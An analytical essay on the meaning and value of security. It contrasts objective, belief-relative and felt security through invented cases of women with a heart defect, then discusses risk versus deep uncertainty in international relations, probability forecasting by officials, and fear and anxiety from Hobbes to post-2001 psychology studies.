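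A different defence of objective security starts from goods that have to be robust. On the philosopher Philip Pettit's account, a friend is someone who would still care for you if your circumstances were different, for example if you were poor. Bao might seem to have had less of such goods than Carol, because she could so easily have lost much of what she enjoyed. Herington points out that security concerns how things will probably go from here, while robustness concerns how they would go if the present were different. If a rich man's companions like him only for his money, and he is very unlikely to lose it, their care is secure but not robust. The same is true of the safety of a small state that a stronger neighbour spares only because of a lucrative pipeline that neither side will close.

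### Planning and the case of Dina

Herington takes the most trouble to answer John (2011), who rejects the idea that the value of security lies in freedom from fear in *Security, Knowledge and Well-being*. In Herington's summary, John argues that people need to be able to make reasonable plans, that a plan is reasonable only if the beliefs behind it are likely to be true, and that nearly every plan assumes the planner will survive. Someone whose survival is in serious doubt therefore lacks something important, whether she knows it or not, so on this view Bao was worse off than Carol after all.

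Herington replies by introducing a fourth woman, Dina, who believes she has Ava's heart defect. Her heart is sound, and she has a great deal of evidence that it is. In this version of the story, Ava and Dina both make only very short-term plans, achieve little and die at the same age.

| | Actual chance of surviving ten years | Chance she believes she has | Likely feeling | Does her evidence support her belief? |
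|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ava | 3% | 3% | Fear | Yes |
| Bao | 3% | Close to 100% | Calm | Yes |
| Carol | Close to 100% | Close to 100% | Calm | Yes |
| Dina | Close to 100% | 3% | Fear | No |

John's argument implies that Dina is better off than Ava, because her vital needs are secure and she could reasonably plan for old age. Herington disagrees because people have to plan with the beliefs they actually hold. Neither woman expects to live long enough to complete a plan that takes more than a year or two. (With Ava's heart, the chance of surviving two years is 49 percent.) Bao, however, plans as freely as Carol. Herington concludes that planners need belief-relative security, and that its value goes beyond preventing fear.

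Daemen accepts his case against John but thinks he overstates what planning requires. People often make conditional plans, such as to start a family if they find a caring partner, and these plans are not irrational. Ava could likewise plan for the years she might have, as long as she does not believe that she will definitely die. The benefit of believing that one is safe is efficiency. Someone who fears attack on the street may take taxis everywhere or stay at home, while someone who feels sure of her safety can spend the money and time on something else. The saving is complete only if the belief is true, because a person who skips health insurance and then falls ill has gained nothing.

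Daemen is right that Ava can make plans. But with a 3 percent chance of living ten more years, a ten-year plan to qualify as a surgeon would take up most of the time she probably has left. Her belief makes long plans a poor bet, though not irrational, and that may be enough for Herington's argument. This also gives governments a reason to inform people like Dina, whose hearts need no treatment.

### Does security require warrant?

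John's definition of security, as Daemen quotes it, adds the element of warrant. A person has complete physical security if there is warrant for her to believe that she will continue to meet her physical needs "across the range of plausible futures", and "this belief would be true". The word "would" means that she does not have to hold the belief. Dina therefore counts as secure despite her terror, while Bao does not, because her belief in her own health is false.

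It is less clear what warrant adds to truth. Herington thinks it adds nothing, because he reads John as saying that warrant depends on how the world is and not on what the believer can tell. On this reading, the definition amounts to fact-relative security that is certain or nearly so. But John also draws on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. If warrant requires a reliable process, a true belief can lack it.

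In a fifth case, half of Edith's relatives have Ava's defect. No doctor in her country has a scanner, but a fortune-teller assures her that her heart is sound, and it happens to be. Her belief is true but unwarranted, because fortune-tellers are no good at diagnosing hearts. Bao, by contrast, had warrant by ordinary standards for her false belief, since a laboratory report is normally excellent evidence of health.

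If security required warrant, Edith would become more secure on the day the first scanner arrived, although nothing about her heart had changed. It is simpler to say that she was safe all along but nobody was entitled to be confident of it. Warrant is then a property of claims about security, not part of security itself. People still need warrant in practice, because Edith cannot directly observe the facts about her heart when she decides how to live, just as the French could not directly observe the probability of a German invasion.

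### Does security include freedom from fear?

The *Oxford English Dictionary* gives both objective and subjective meanings of "security". Welch prefers to keep only the objective ones, and in *The Meaning of 'Security'*, a chapter of his book, he defines security as "an objective condition of relative safety from harm". How secure people feel is a poor guide to how secure they are. Most passengers on the *Titanic* were convinced that the ship was unsinkable, and people commonly underestimate the safety of air travel.

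Welch also argues that "feeling secure" just means believing, rightly or wrongly, that one is secure, whereas nobody can explain being secure in terms of states of mind. He concludes that the objective condition must come first. This is persuasive for belief, but it does not account for someone with an anxiety disorder who believes she is safe yet does not feel calm. He also objects, on practical grounds, that if security were a state of mind, governments could justify spending money on irrational phobias while neglecting things that were really in danger.

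On Welch's definition, Ava and Bao are equally insecure, and Carol and Dina are equally secure. A cardiologist deciding whom to treat would group the four women the same way. But the definition does not cover a problem that Ava and Dina have and the other two lack.

In *Safety and security*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2012) thinks that fear is part of insecurity itself. He begins with what he calls the pure safety conception, which holds that people are secure to the extent that they are unlikely to die or be injured. One of his objections is that people who spend their days cowering in sealed rooms may be safe from attack, but nobody would call them secure. Another is that fear is debilitating whether or not the danger is real, so reducing it is a separate part of making people secure.

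Waldron acknowledges that including fear in the definition of security creates a dilemma. Suppose that many Americans in 2006 feared terrorism as much as would have been reasonable in Israel, where attacks were more frequent. Should their government have adopted measures suited to Israel to calm them? Refusing seems condescending to people whose fear is real, but agreeing means basing policy on a mistake. Some would take this as a reason to leave fear out of the definition, as Welch does. Waldron replies that "we should not define our concepts just to avoid difficult questions".

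Waldron's more original suggestion is that security may be a way of enjoying other goods, as well as a good in itself. People can enjoy their health, property or religious freedom securely or insecurely. To enjoy them securely, they need an assurance of safety that they can build on in advance. Turning out to be safe is not enough, and Waldron says that people cannot use their safety if survival comes only at the end of "a long process of shivering terror". If Ava was terrified, this describes her thirties.

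"Assurance", however, can mean either confidence or a guarantee, and Bao's case shows why the difference matters. She was confident enough to enjoy her life, but her confidence came from a clerical error. Waldron's model is the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's account of property, in which the law guarantees that owners will keep what they have and owners rely on that guarantee. Only Carol had both a guarantee and the confidence to rely on it. Bao was confident without a guarantee, while Dina had good medical evidence, which is close to a guarantee, but could not bring herself to rely on it.

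Baldwin defines security as a low probability of damage to acquired values. Those values can include peace of mind, so we can take fear seriously without redefining security. Ava's peace of mind has already been damaged, whatever happens to her heart. Bao's is intact, but it will last only until someone at the laboratory notices the mistake. Talk of "subjective security" tends to blur the difference between Bao's calm today and the probability that she will still be calm next year.

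Listing peace of mind also answers much of Welch's worry about phobias. A government that spends money on calming people has to say so, and others can ask whether the money would do more good elsewhere. Waldron could reply that Baldwin makes fear optional, since the decision to list it depends on the purpose. That is an advantage when comparing policies, because some, such as building codes, can succeed without changing how anyone feels.

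### Security as sureness

Daemen goes furthest in the other direction, combining fact, belief and feeling in a single ideal, "security as sureness". A person has it in full when she is bound to enjoy a good, believes that she will and has no fear about it. Each part comes in degrees. Daemen nevertheless objects to Herington's definition of security as a probability, because a probability is a scale, like height, and only a position on a scale can affect someone's life. Since both philosophers accept degrees of security, the disagreement has little practical effect.

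Suppose an employer is about to extend a worker's contract, but the worker does not know this and worries about losing her job. Welch would say that the job is secure and the worker is mistaken. Daemen doubts that most people would call this full job security. Daemen seems right about how people talk, though they might equally say that the job was safe all along and that someone should have told her.

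In 2022 Daemen required only that the belief be true, not that the believer have good grounds for it. *Just to be sure?* (Daemen 2024) is stricter and requires both the belief and the absence of fear to be "appropriate". A renter has security of her home if her landlord plans to go on letting it to her and if, because she is aware of those plans, she believes she can stay and does not fear losing it. Calm that comes from her own psychology instead does not count. Edith, who trusts her fortune-teller, would have full security on the 2022 account but not on the 2024 one.

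Carol is the only one of the five women who has security as sureness in full, and hers is plainly the best position. The ideal is convincing as a description of what people hope for, but it is less useful as a definition because it groups Ava, Bao, Dina and Edith together as people who lack full security, when each needs something different. Bao needs a correct diagnosis and treatment for her heart, Dina needs someone to persuade her that her test results are sound, and Edith needs a scanner. Even if Ava's defect can't be treated, someone may be able to help her with her fear. It is easier to decide what to do if we keep fact, belief, feeling and warrant separate and say which one is missing.

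### Who believes or fears when a state does?

Everything so far concerns individual people. Baldwin says that most of his analysis applies, with suitable changes, to a person, a family, a state or humanity. The changes are small for objective security, because a state also has some probability of losing things it values, such as its territory or independence. But Waldron warns that national security concerns the integrity and power of the state as an institution, which may or may not make ordinary citizens safer. Isaac Taylor, in *Security: A Political Account*, connects the security of states to that of citizens by arguing that the value of security lies mainly in protecting the autonomy of individuals.

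Belief is harder to transfer from individuals to states. Suppose that a country's intelligence service puts the chance of invasion next year at 2 percent, its president puts it at 20 percent and half the public expects war. Averaging these figures would produce a number that nobody believes. One could count only the president's view, since leaders make the key decisions about international security, as Welch notes. That works when one person decides, but many governments decide collectively, and a group's beliefs can be inconsistent even when each member's beliefs are consistent.

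For example, three ministers agree that an attack is likely only if the neighbour is both able and willing. They vote as follows.

| Minister | Is the neighbour able to attack? | Is it willing to? | Is an attack likely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Foreign affairs | Yes | No | No |
| Finance | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The cabinet holds by majority that the neighbour is able to attack, that it is willing to attack and that an attack is unlikely. The last judgment suggests that the state believes itself secure, while the first two together suggest that it does not. A government can avoid the contradiction by adopting a rule, for instance that the vote on the last question is final. What "the state" believes then depends on its procedures as well as on what its ministers think.

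A state's beliefs are hard to infer from its actions, because different beliefs can lead to the same action. Wolfers cites France's 1923 occupation of the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, as the behaviour of a country dissatisfied with its degree of security. But French ministers might have ordered it because they calmly judged Germany dangerous, or because they gave in to a frightened public while thinking the danger slight. Wolfers observed that groups within a nation differ widely in their reactions to the same situation, and that nations often settle for less protection than their statesmen and generals think they need.

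A cabinet can vote on a state's official estimate of a danger, but it has no such procedure for deciding whether the state is afraid. When people say that France feared Germany, they may mean that its leaders were afraid, that its people were, or that France acted as a frightened person would. Someone is actually afraid only in the first two cases. Herington's argument that fear makes a life worse therefore applies to a state's citizens and officials, not to the state itself. His point about planning applies more easily to states, because governments also have to decide whether to start projects such as a dam that will take twenty years to build.

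It matters which citizens are afraid. Waldron imagines that the only way to calm the public's fear of terrorism is to lock up all the young Muslim men in the cities. Average fear might fall, and a government could announce that the nation felt more secure, but the men and their families would have lost both their safety and their peace of mind. Waldron argues that the reassured majority may lose something too, because people who used to feel secure as Americans would now feel secure only as white Americans, or as Americans who do not look Arab.

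## What uncertainty means in theories of international relations

Ava's doctors could tell her that she had a 30 percent chance of dying from her heart defect each year because, presumably, they had records of many patients with the same defect. A government estimating the chance that its neighbour will invade next year has no such records. Its country may have suffered two invasions in two centuries, by different enemies with different weapons. Yet Baldwin's definition of security as a low probability of damage to acquired values seems to require the same kind of number in both cases.

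### Risk and deep uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction between risk, where people can measure the chances, and uncertainty, where they cannot, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). A champagne maker does not know which bottles will burst, but knows from experience roughly how many will, and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. A manufacturer deciding whether to build a larger factory has to rely on judgment, because the situation is too unlike any other for past cases to give reliable odds.

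The manufacturer's problem is often called deep uncertainty, and it has two degrees. The political scientist Peter Katzenstein (2025) writes in *"An Imaginary Knowledge of the Perfect Truth" Meets the Risk-Uncertainty Conundrum* that with terrorism, people know what kind of event to expect but cannot calculate its probability. Insurers who sell terrorism cover might dispute that the probability cannot be calculated. With technologies not yet invented, people know neither the events nor their probabilities.

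In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, an American economist who also worked on nuclear strategy, used an urn to show that people treat known and unknown chances differently. The urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mix. You may bet on the colour of one ball drawn at random.

| Bet | Wins $100 if the ball is | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Red | 1/3 |
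| B | Black | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| C | Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| D | Black or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer A to B and also prefer D to C. If all they want is the best chance of winning, no set of probabilities can justify both choices. Preferring A to B implies believing that red is more likely than black. Yellow wins in both C and D, so preferring D to C implies believing that black is more likely than red. These people are avoiding bets whose chances they do not know, rather than acting on a private estimate of the mix.

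Not everyone agrees that this is reasonable. Howard Raiffa, another decision theorist, replied that you can remove the unknown chance by tossing a coin and betting on black if it lands heads and yellow if it lands tails. If the urn holds *b* black balls, the chance of winning is ½ × *b*/90 + ½ × (60 − *b*)/90, which is one third whatever *b* is, so the bet is as good as betting on red. But this requires two opposite bets that pay the same, and a government worried about an invasion can seldom find such a pair.

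Ellsberg was challenging the statistician Leonard Savage, a founder of Bayesian decision theory. In that theory, a rational person gives every possibility a probability, revises the probabilities as evidence arrives and chooses the option with the best expected result. According to *Making decisions in large worlds*, Savage held that the theory is valid only in a "small world", where people can always think through their choices before they act, and not in a "large world", where some possibilities can't be assessed until they arise.

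Katzenstein uses Savage's terms and equates small worlds with risk and large worlds with uncertainty, but the two distinctions do not quite match. Ellsberg's urn is a small world because anyone can list every outcome in advance, but the probabilities are unknown. Chess has public rules and no dice, but no player can follow every line of play to its end, and Savage thought even chess was too large to plan completely. In an international crisis, usually the probabilities are unknown and the list of outcomes is incomplete.

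### Four meanings of uncertainty

Nearly all international relations theorists agree that uncertainty matters. In *Uncertain about Uncertainty* (2007), the political scientist Brian Rathbun argued that they mean four different things by it. Realists mean fear, rationalists mean ignorance, cognitive scholars mean confusion, and constructivists mean indeterminacy.

An invented case shows how they differ. A country's neighbour moves 40,000 soldiers to within 30 kilometres of the border and calls it an exercise. The neighbour usually announces its exercises weeks ahead, but this time it gave no notice. Satellite photographs show that the troops have set up field hospitals.

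For realists, a government's uncertainty about a neighbour comes from anarchy. The neighbour could do it great harm, and no higher authority would prevent this. More information helps little, because even a full transcript of the neighbour's cabinet meetings would show only what its ministers intend now, and they may change their minds or lose office to people with other plans. Realists therefore think the government should look at what the neighbour could do and keep its own forces strong, though they disagree about whether it should assume the worst. Rathbun's word "fear" can mislead here, because a calm minister could reason the same way.

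Rationalists trace uncertainty to private information. A neighbouring state's leaders know whether they plan to attack, but they have reasons to lie about it. On this view, more information helps if it is credible, so a government should look for behaviour that an attacker would find damaging to imitate.

Suppose the government starts by putting the chance of a planned attack at 10 percent. It thinks that 80 percent of armies preparing to attack would set up field hospitals, as would 20 percent of armies on exercise. In 100 such situations, it would expect 10 planned attacks, 8 with hospitals, and 90 exercises, 18 with hospitals. The photographs of hospitals therefore raise its estimate of the chance of an attack to 8 in 26, or about 31 percent. The neighbour's assurance that this is only an exercise does not change the estimate, because an attacker would give it too.

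An offer to let foreign officers inspect the troops, by contrast, would be evidence against an attack. If 5 percent of attackers and 50 percent of armies on exercise would make such an offer, whether or not they had hospitals, the 8 attacks shrink to 0.4 and the 18 exercises to 9. The chance of an attack falls to about 4 percent.

This arithmetic assumes that everyone reads the photographs the same way. An analyst who has watched the neighbour's exercises for ten years may think field hospitals are equally common in both cases, and so keep the estimate at 10 percent. In the cognitive approach, uncertainty comes from ambiguous evidence and from the limits of the people interpreting it, who rely on memory, analogy and existing beliefs. More information may help them, but it may also overwhelm them or strengthen their initial opinions.

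The remedy is to compare several explanations and ask what we would expect to see if each were true. In 2002 American intelligence analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to build centrifuges for enriching uranium, but the tubes were for conventional rockets. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) suggests that asking how likely it was that Iraq was building nuclear weapons may have made the error worse. Analysts might have avoided it if they had compared centrifuges, rockets and other possible uses for the tubes.

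Constructivists doubt that the exercise has a single meaning to discover. The neighbour's leaders may not have decided what they want. The missing announcement is suspicious only because the two countries customarily give notice. Shared rules and a history of good relations can remove this kind of uncertainty, but secret intelligence cannot. The government should also consider how its response will affect what the exercise becomes. A public accusation may turn a show of strength into a confrontation, while a routine query between military headquarters may help keep it an exercise.

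Katzenstein's account of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis in the book's conclusion, *Re-sizing Worlds* (2025), is constructivist in this sense. Washington saw the Soviet missiles in Cuba as offensive and secretive, Moscow saw them as protection for an ally, and Havana saw the crisis as one episode in a long history of American hostility. He concludes that the meaning attached to the missiles, not the missiles themselves, created the crisis. This goes too far, because the missiles could destroy American cities whatever meaning anyone attached to them. But it helps explain why each government thought its own conduct was defensive.

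The four schools partly answer different questions. Rationalists have the best advice for finding out this week whether the neighbour plans to attack, while realists warn mainly about what it may intend in later years. The cognitive approach applies to anyone who follows either piece of advice. The deepest disagreement is between rationalists and constructivists, over whether the neighbour has a settled intention to discover. It may have one in some crises and not in others, and the government cannot assume it knows which kind of crisis it is in.

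### Katzenstein's case against risk alone

Katzenstein's *Entanglements in World Politics* (2025) argues that risk and uncertainty always occur together in world politics, but most scholars study only risk. He compares small worlds to well-pruned gardens and large worlds to jungles, and says we live in parks, where the two meet. The idea continues his earlier work with Lucia Seybert, *Uncertainty, Risk, Power and the Limits of International Relations Theory*, which described a world of "risk mixed with uncertainty".

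Katzenstein's best example is nuclear deterrence. A threat to start a nuclear war deliberately is hard to believe, because carrying it out would probably destroy the country that made it. The strategist Thomas Schelling proposed a "threat that leaves something to chance", in which a leader lets a crisis become dangerous enough that it might get out of hand. Governments can count warheads and measure their range, but this threat depends on events that neither side fully controls. Katzenstein argues that deterrence would lose its force without this uncertainty.

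Katzenstein thinks scholars have tried two ways of turning uncertainty into risk, and that both fail. One is to count how often things happened in the past, as if world politics were a casino whose results cluster around an average. He argues that politics instead has "fat tails": extreme events are much more common than a bell curve would suggest. The other way is Bayesian, in which people start with their own estimates and new evidence should gradually bring them together. He objects that people with different worldviews need not converge. Analysts who disagree about field hospitals could study photographs of them for years and still disagree.

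Neither objection rules out probabilities altogether. A distribution with fat tails is still a probability distribution, so the first objection is a reason to use a better curve. The second shows that two informed people can reach different probability estimates and that evidence may not settle who is right. That gives analysts a reason to distrust any single estimate, but not to stop making estimates.

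Katzenstein also lists events that surprised him, including the collapse of the Soviet Union, the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Arab Spring and the fall of the Assad regime in 2024. He reports that the neorealist Kenneth Waltz bet around 1980 that the Soviet Union would last another century. Singh, in a review of *Entanglements in World Politics*, declares that "our models are broken" and notes that the war in Ukraine was not supposed to become a trench stalemate. These failures are serious, but a list of surprises cannot show how often experts are wrong, because it leaves out the times they were right.

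Katzenstein's most disturbing case is Russia in the early 1990s, where American economists advised a rapid move to a market economy. Millions of workers lost their jobs, and male life expectancy fell from 64 to 57 between 1991 and 1994. Katzenstein attributes the failure partly to models that included only risk and left out the uncertainty that an unprecedented experiment would create. This is possible, but economists can also give disastrous advice by misjudging ordinary risks, and the case does not help distinguish between the two explanations.

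Scholars had debated an earlier version of the argument in the *International Theory Book Symposium on Peter J. Katzenstein and Lucia A. Seybert* (2020). The pair's book *Protean Power* (2018) held that improvised and innovative responses to uncertainty have a power distinct from the power to control others. Zürn (2020), in *Unknown effects of social innovations*, was sympathetic. He recalled a meeting at a German high school in the late 1970s, where scientists defending nuclear power had an answer for every accident the pupils could imagine. Then some of his friends said that nobody could know all the possibilities, and that the unknown ones were the most dangerous. The scientists immediately lost the upper hand because they now had to prove that they knew the unknown.

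The pupils had a point, but it counts equally against every new technology and against abandoning nuclear power. One of Zürn's objections to the book is similar. If unknown possibilities are always present, uncertainty is the same everywhere, so it cannot explain why situations turn out differently. He prefers the sociologist Ulrich Beck's idea of a "risk society", which takes into account how large a catastrophe the unknown could produce. By that standard, a nuclear power station differs from a windmill, although both may have unexpected effects.

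Zürn was writing about the 2018 book, but his objection also applies to the new one, in which risk is "always coupled with uncertainty". Katzenstein now offers ways to tell small worlds from large ones. In a small world, for example, conditions are uniform and processes don't change. But he also says we can be fairly confident which one we were in only after the moment has passed, so the distinction is little help to a government while the soldiers are still at the border.

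### The case for stating probabilities

Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, argued in *War and Chance* (2019) that foreign policy analysts can and should estimate probabilities even for unique events. These estimates express how strongly the evidence supports a belief and do not require a long run of similar cases. He and several colleagues had also examined hundreds of thousands of forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament and found that replacing the forecasters' numbers with broad verbal categories made the forecasts less accurate.

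Whether estimates are good can be judged from many events, but not from a single one, as the German invasion of 1940 illustrated. Generals' judgments are well calibrated if they win about 70 percent of the battles they give themselves a 70 percent chance of winning, however different those battles are.

In Friedman's 2025 study, 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners estimated the chance that various statements were true. They took the surveys at four military education programmes, judging 30 to 40 statements each and making 63,130 assessments in all. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true 57 percent of the time, and those they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time. Even when they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

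He also gave each official a Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 90 percent scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false, while someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The average official scored 0.28, and 68 percent of them did worse than they would have by always answering 50 percent.

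The officials could generally tell which statements were more likely to be true, but their overconfidence cancelled out this advantage. At the accuracy Friedman found, an official who says 90 percent can expect a score of about 0.35 on those statements (0.57 × 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.81). Saying 57 percent instead would lower the expected score to about 0.25, even if the official learned nothing new.

Friedman asked some officials how likely it was that the jihadist group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others how likely the reverse was. The average answers to such a pair should add up to 100 percent, but across 280 questions they came to 110. People seem to find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false. Officials who are asked only "Is the neighbour preparing to attack?" may therefore overestimate the chance.

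A randomly chosen group that spent about two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier participants did better, scoring 0.274 on average compared with 0.291 for the others. Officials were also overconfident when they used vague words. Statements they called "almost certain" turned out to be false 32 percent of the time.

The surveys mostly asked about existing facts, and the officials answered quickly. The forecasts that Friedman included showed even more overconfidence, though they may have been harder. But he also cites a study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes of 1,514 forecasts from the actual work of a Canadian intelligence unit, which found the analysts too cautious. His evidence shows that people can test and improve probability judgments about world politics, something Knight's distinction seems to put in doubt. It does not show that official threat assessments are generally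 exaggerated.

Katzenstein's own evidence is a weaker objection to forecasting than it seems. He reports that members of the US central bank's policy committee made 360 forecasts of each of four economic variables between 1992 and 1998, and that fewer than 4 percent were exactly right. But a forecast of 2.1 percent inflation is useful if the true figure is 2.2. He also grants that scientific forecasting of world politics has had encouraging results over three to five years, and describes "super forecasters" who work in small teams and are almost twice as accurate as untrained experts working alone.

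Friedman's method has the same limit as Savage's, which is that someone has to write a question before anyone can answer it. Good calibration on listed questions is weak evidence of how well people can anticipate events that nobody thought to list, such as the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which no survey in 1980 would have asked about.

### When nobody can state the probability

Baldwin's definition does not require anyone to know the probability of damage, so a country can be secure without being able to prove it. Rationalists can therefore keep the definition and improve their estimates of that probability as they receive new signals. Cognitive scholars can keep it too, but would attach a wide margin of error to any official estimate.

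Realists have reason to ask how long the probability of attack will stay low. If forecasts are of little use beyond five years and a government needs ten to rebuild its army, a low probability this year offers little reassurance. Constructivists raise a harder problem, which is that the probability can depend on what the government itself does. If a neighbour's leaders are undecided and will react to the government's response, the chance of an attack may be 3 percent after a routine query and 15 percent after a mobilisation. A single figure is therefore meaningless unless the forecaster states which response it assumes.

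Katzenstein's argument is a reason to pay more attention to damage that no one has foreseen. He describes a method called decision making under deep uncertainty, in which analysts simulate thousands of possible futures and look for policies that work tolerably well in a wide range of them. Spare hospital beds, for example, are useful after an unforeseen invasion, earthquake or epidemic. They make a country more secure by Baldwin's definition, even if no one can say how secure it is.

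Governments still have to decide how much to spend, but they can often do so without an exact probability. In the gas storage example, a long interruption would do $5 billion in damage, and spending the money for each block on hospitals instead would bring benefits worth $80 million. A block is worth building if it lowers the yearly chance of an interruption by more than 1.6 percentage points, because 1.6 percent of $5 billion is $80 million. The minister does not need to know whether that chance is 4 percent or 9 percent to begin with. If all reasonable estimates of the reduction are above 1.6 points, or all are below it, the uncertainty does not affect the decision. If they range from half a point to three points, the calculation does not settle the question, and the minister has to judge whether it would be worse to build a block that was not worth building or to leave out one that was.

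## Fear and anxiety as responses to danger

When figures do not show how serious a danger is, ministers and citizens may judge it by how frightened they are. This is sensible only if fear tends to match the danger. In the original sense of "security", a person without fear was secure by definition, so whether the fear matched the danger did not matter.

### From peace of mind to the gallows

The Latin *securitas*, freedom from care, joins *sine* ("without") to *cura* ("care"). Neocleous, in *Securitati perpetuae*, points out that *cura* could mean either worry or loving attention, so being without it could be good or bad. Cicero meant the good kind, a private peace of mind that he distinguished from *salus*, the safety of the people. Under the emperors, the word appeared on coins and increasingly described something the state provided.

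Christian writers dwelt on the bad kind of security. Augustine taught that true security comes only after death, through God, and Gregory the Great warned that security is "often the parent of negligence". English preachers of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries denounced it as a sinful sleep. The passengers who trusted the *Titanic* had this kind of security.

Between 1337 and 1339 Ambrogio Lorenzetti painted frescoes of good and bad government for the council chamber in Siena. A figure of Securitas hovers above the well-governed city. In one hand she holds a banner that tells everyone to "go about without fear", and in the other a gallows with a hanged man. Neocleous concludes that the citizens have to fear their protector as well.

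### Hobbes on fear

In *De Cive* (1642), Thomas Hobbes defined fear as "a certain foresight of future evil" and included distrust and precaution in it as well as flight. By this definition, people who lock their doors at night are fearful even if they feel calm.

Hobbes's argument begins with people who have no common ruler. Anyone might kill anyone else, so they live in "continual feare and danger of violent death", and this fear gives them a reason to submit to a sovereign. But they have little reason to keep a promise to obey if they can break it without consequence, so the sovereign has to threaten them with "the terrour of some punishment". The state therefore solves the problem of fear but also rules by fear. Subjects exchange an unpredictable fear of everybody for a more predictable fear of one power, whose punishment they can usually avoid by keeping the law.

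The exchange is worthwhile only if the sovereign is predictable. John Locke later objected that it would be foolish to escape from polecats and foxes by running to a lion. Hobbes thought that life "can never be without Desire, nor without Fear", so he did not promise peace of mind.

Neocleous observes that Hobbes never used the word "insecurity", and that the opposite of security in his work is fear. Hobbes describes fear as "foresight of future evil", which is a belief about what may happen more than a feeling. Someone can foresee a burglary calmly, for example. Hobbes's view therefore fits a definition of security based on the probability of harm at least as well as one based on freedom from fear.

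### Fear and anxiety

A person afraid of burglars knows what they fear, but people can also feel uneasy without being able to say what they are afraid of. Kinnvall and Mitzen (2020), in *Anxiety, fear, and ontological security in world politics*, call this unease anxiety and treat it as a mood rather than a kind of fear. Fear prompts people to fight or flee. Anxiety can lead to paralysis or compulsive repetition, but also to excitement and new ventures, because an open future contains opportunities as well as disasters.

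Kinnvall and Mitzen write about "ontological security", a person's or group's sense of being a stable self that continues through time. People maintain it through routines and stories about who they are, and a financial crisis or a pandemic can disrupt both. Kinnvall and Mitzen argue that realists have assumed fear is the main emotion of international politics and have paid too little attention to anxiety.

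Fear and anxiety call for different policies. If a country's citizens fear the 40,000 soldiers across the border, a withdrawal should calm them. If they are anxious because familiar jobs and customs are disappearing, neither a withdrawal nor a larger army will do much for them. Yet leaders have a reason to offer the army anyway, because naming an enemy turns vague unease into fear of something the government can promise to remove. Kinnvall and Mitzen list scapegoating, border walls and citizens trading their freedoms for a promise of absolute security among the likely results. Because the underlying anxiety remains, the government may soon need to name another enemy.

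This would help explain why some governments keep finding new threats after old ones disappear, but the theory is hard to test. Kinnvall and Mitzen admit that fear and anxiety are difficult to separate in practice. *The concept of anxiety in ontological security studies* notes that scholars in the field describe anxiety both as an obstacle to action and as a call to action. A theory that allows for both has to specify when to expect each. One reasonable test is whether public unease falls and stays low after a feared enemy is gone. If it does, fear was probably enough to explain the unease.

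### When is fear fitting?

Philosophers call an emotion fitting when its object has the quality that the emotion attributes to it. Fear, for example, is fitting when its object is dangerous. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson warned against confusing whether an emotion is fitting with whether it is useful or morally good. A climber's fear on a crumbling ledge is fitting even if it makes her hands shake, making her more likely to fall.

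Fittingness also differs from warrant, which depends on a person's evidence. Ava's fear of her heart defect was fitting, while Dina's fear was not, because Dina's heart was sound. Fear would have fitted Bao's situation too, but we cannot criticise her for not feeling it, because her laboratory report gave her no reason to. We can criticise Dina, because she ignored her evidence.

Fear can also be a fitting response to a danger but out of proportion to it. Flying carries some danger, though not enough to justify terror. In the case of the soldiers at the border, the offer of inspections cut the chance of an attack from 31 percent to 4 percent. A minister who is as frightened after the offer as before has stopped responding to the evidence. But no formula gives the right amount of fear for a 4 percent chance of war, which depends partly on how bad the war would be. People who value a disputed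 province differently may therefore disagree about how much fear is fitting, even if they agree on the chance of war.

Anxiety cannot be fitting in the way fear is, because it has no definite object that could be dangerous. It may still suit deep uncertainty, since an anxious official may look for dangers no one has identified, while a calm official waits for evidence about known ones.

### Fear as information

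Some philosophers think emotions work rather like perceptions. On this view, fear can alert people to a danger before they can explain what is wrong, and they can also learn from it what they value. For example, if a woman hears of a fire across town and feels a jolt of fear for a former friend, she learns that the friend still matters to her.

Evidence from psychology partly supports this view. Welch reports in *The Meaning of 'Security'* that people with damage to part of the amygdala, a brain structure involved in fear, have great difficulty perceiving threats. Anxious people notice threats faster and on less evidence, but this sensitivity also causes false alarms. Someone who fears snakes, for example, may be startled by anything with a curved shape.

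In an essay on terrorism, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff writes that emotions "can both confound and support our cognition". That is surely right, but a government needs to know which is happening, and this is hard to tell because fear feels much the same in both cases.

### Fear and anger after September 2001

*Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (2003), by Fischhoff, Jennifer Lerner and two colleagues, reports the main results of a study of how emotions affected Americans' judgments about terrorism. *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center*, by Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues (2003), describes the method in more detail. In November 2001, a nationally representative sample of 973 people aged 13 to 88 completed a survey from home. The researchers randomly assigned them to a fear, anger or sadness group. The fear group wrote about what made them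 most afraid about the terrorist attacks, then saw a picture and heard a recording that warned of anthrax and bioterrorism. The anger group wrote about what made them angry and received material about people in an Arab country celebrating the attacks.

Everyone then estimated the probability of eight events in the next 12 months. Three were routine risks, such as catching flu, and five concerned terrorism: being hurt in an attack, having trouble sleeping, travelling less, screening mail for suspicious items and taking antibiotics for anthrax. Lerner and colleagues found that fear raised estimates of risk and anger lowered them. The same pattern appeared among people who were already fearful or angry. Women gave higher estimates than men, and differences in emotion explained 60 to 80 percent of the gap.

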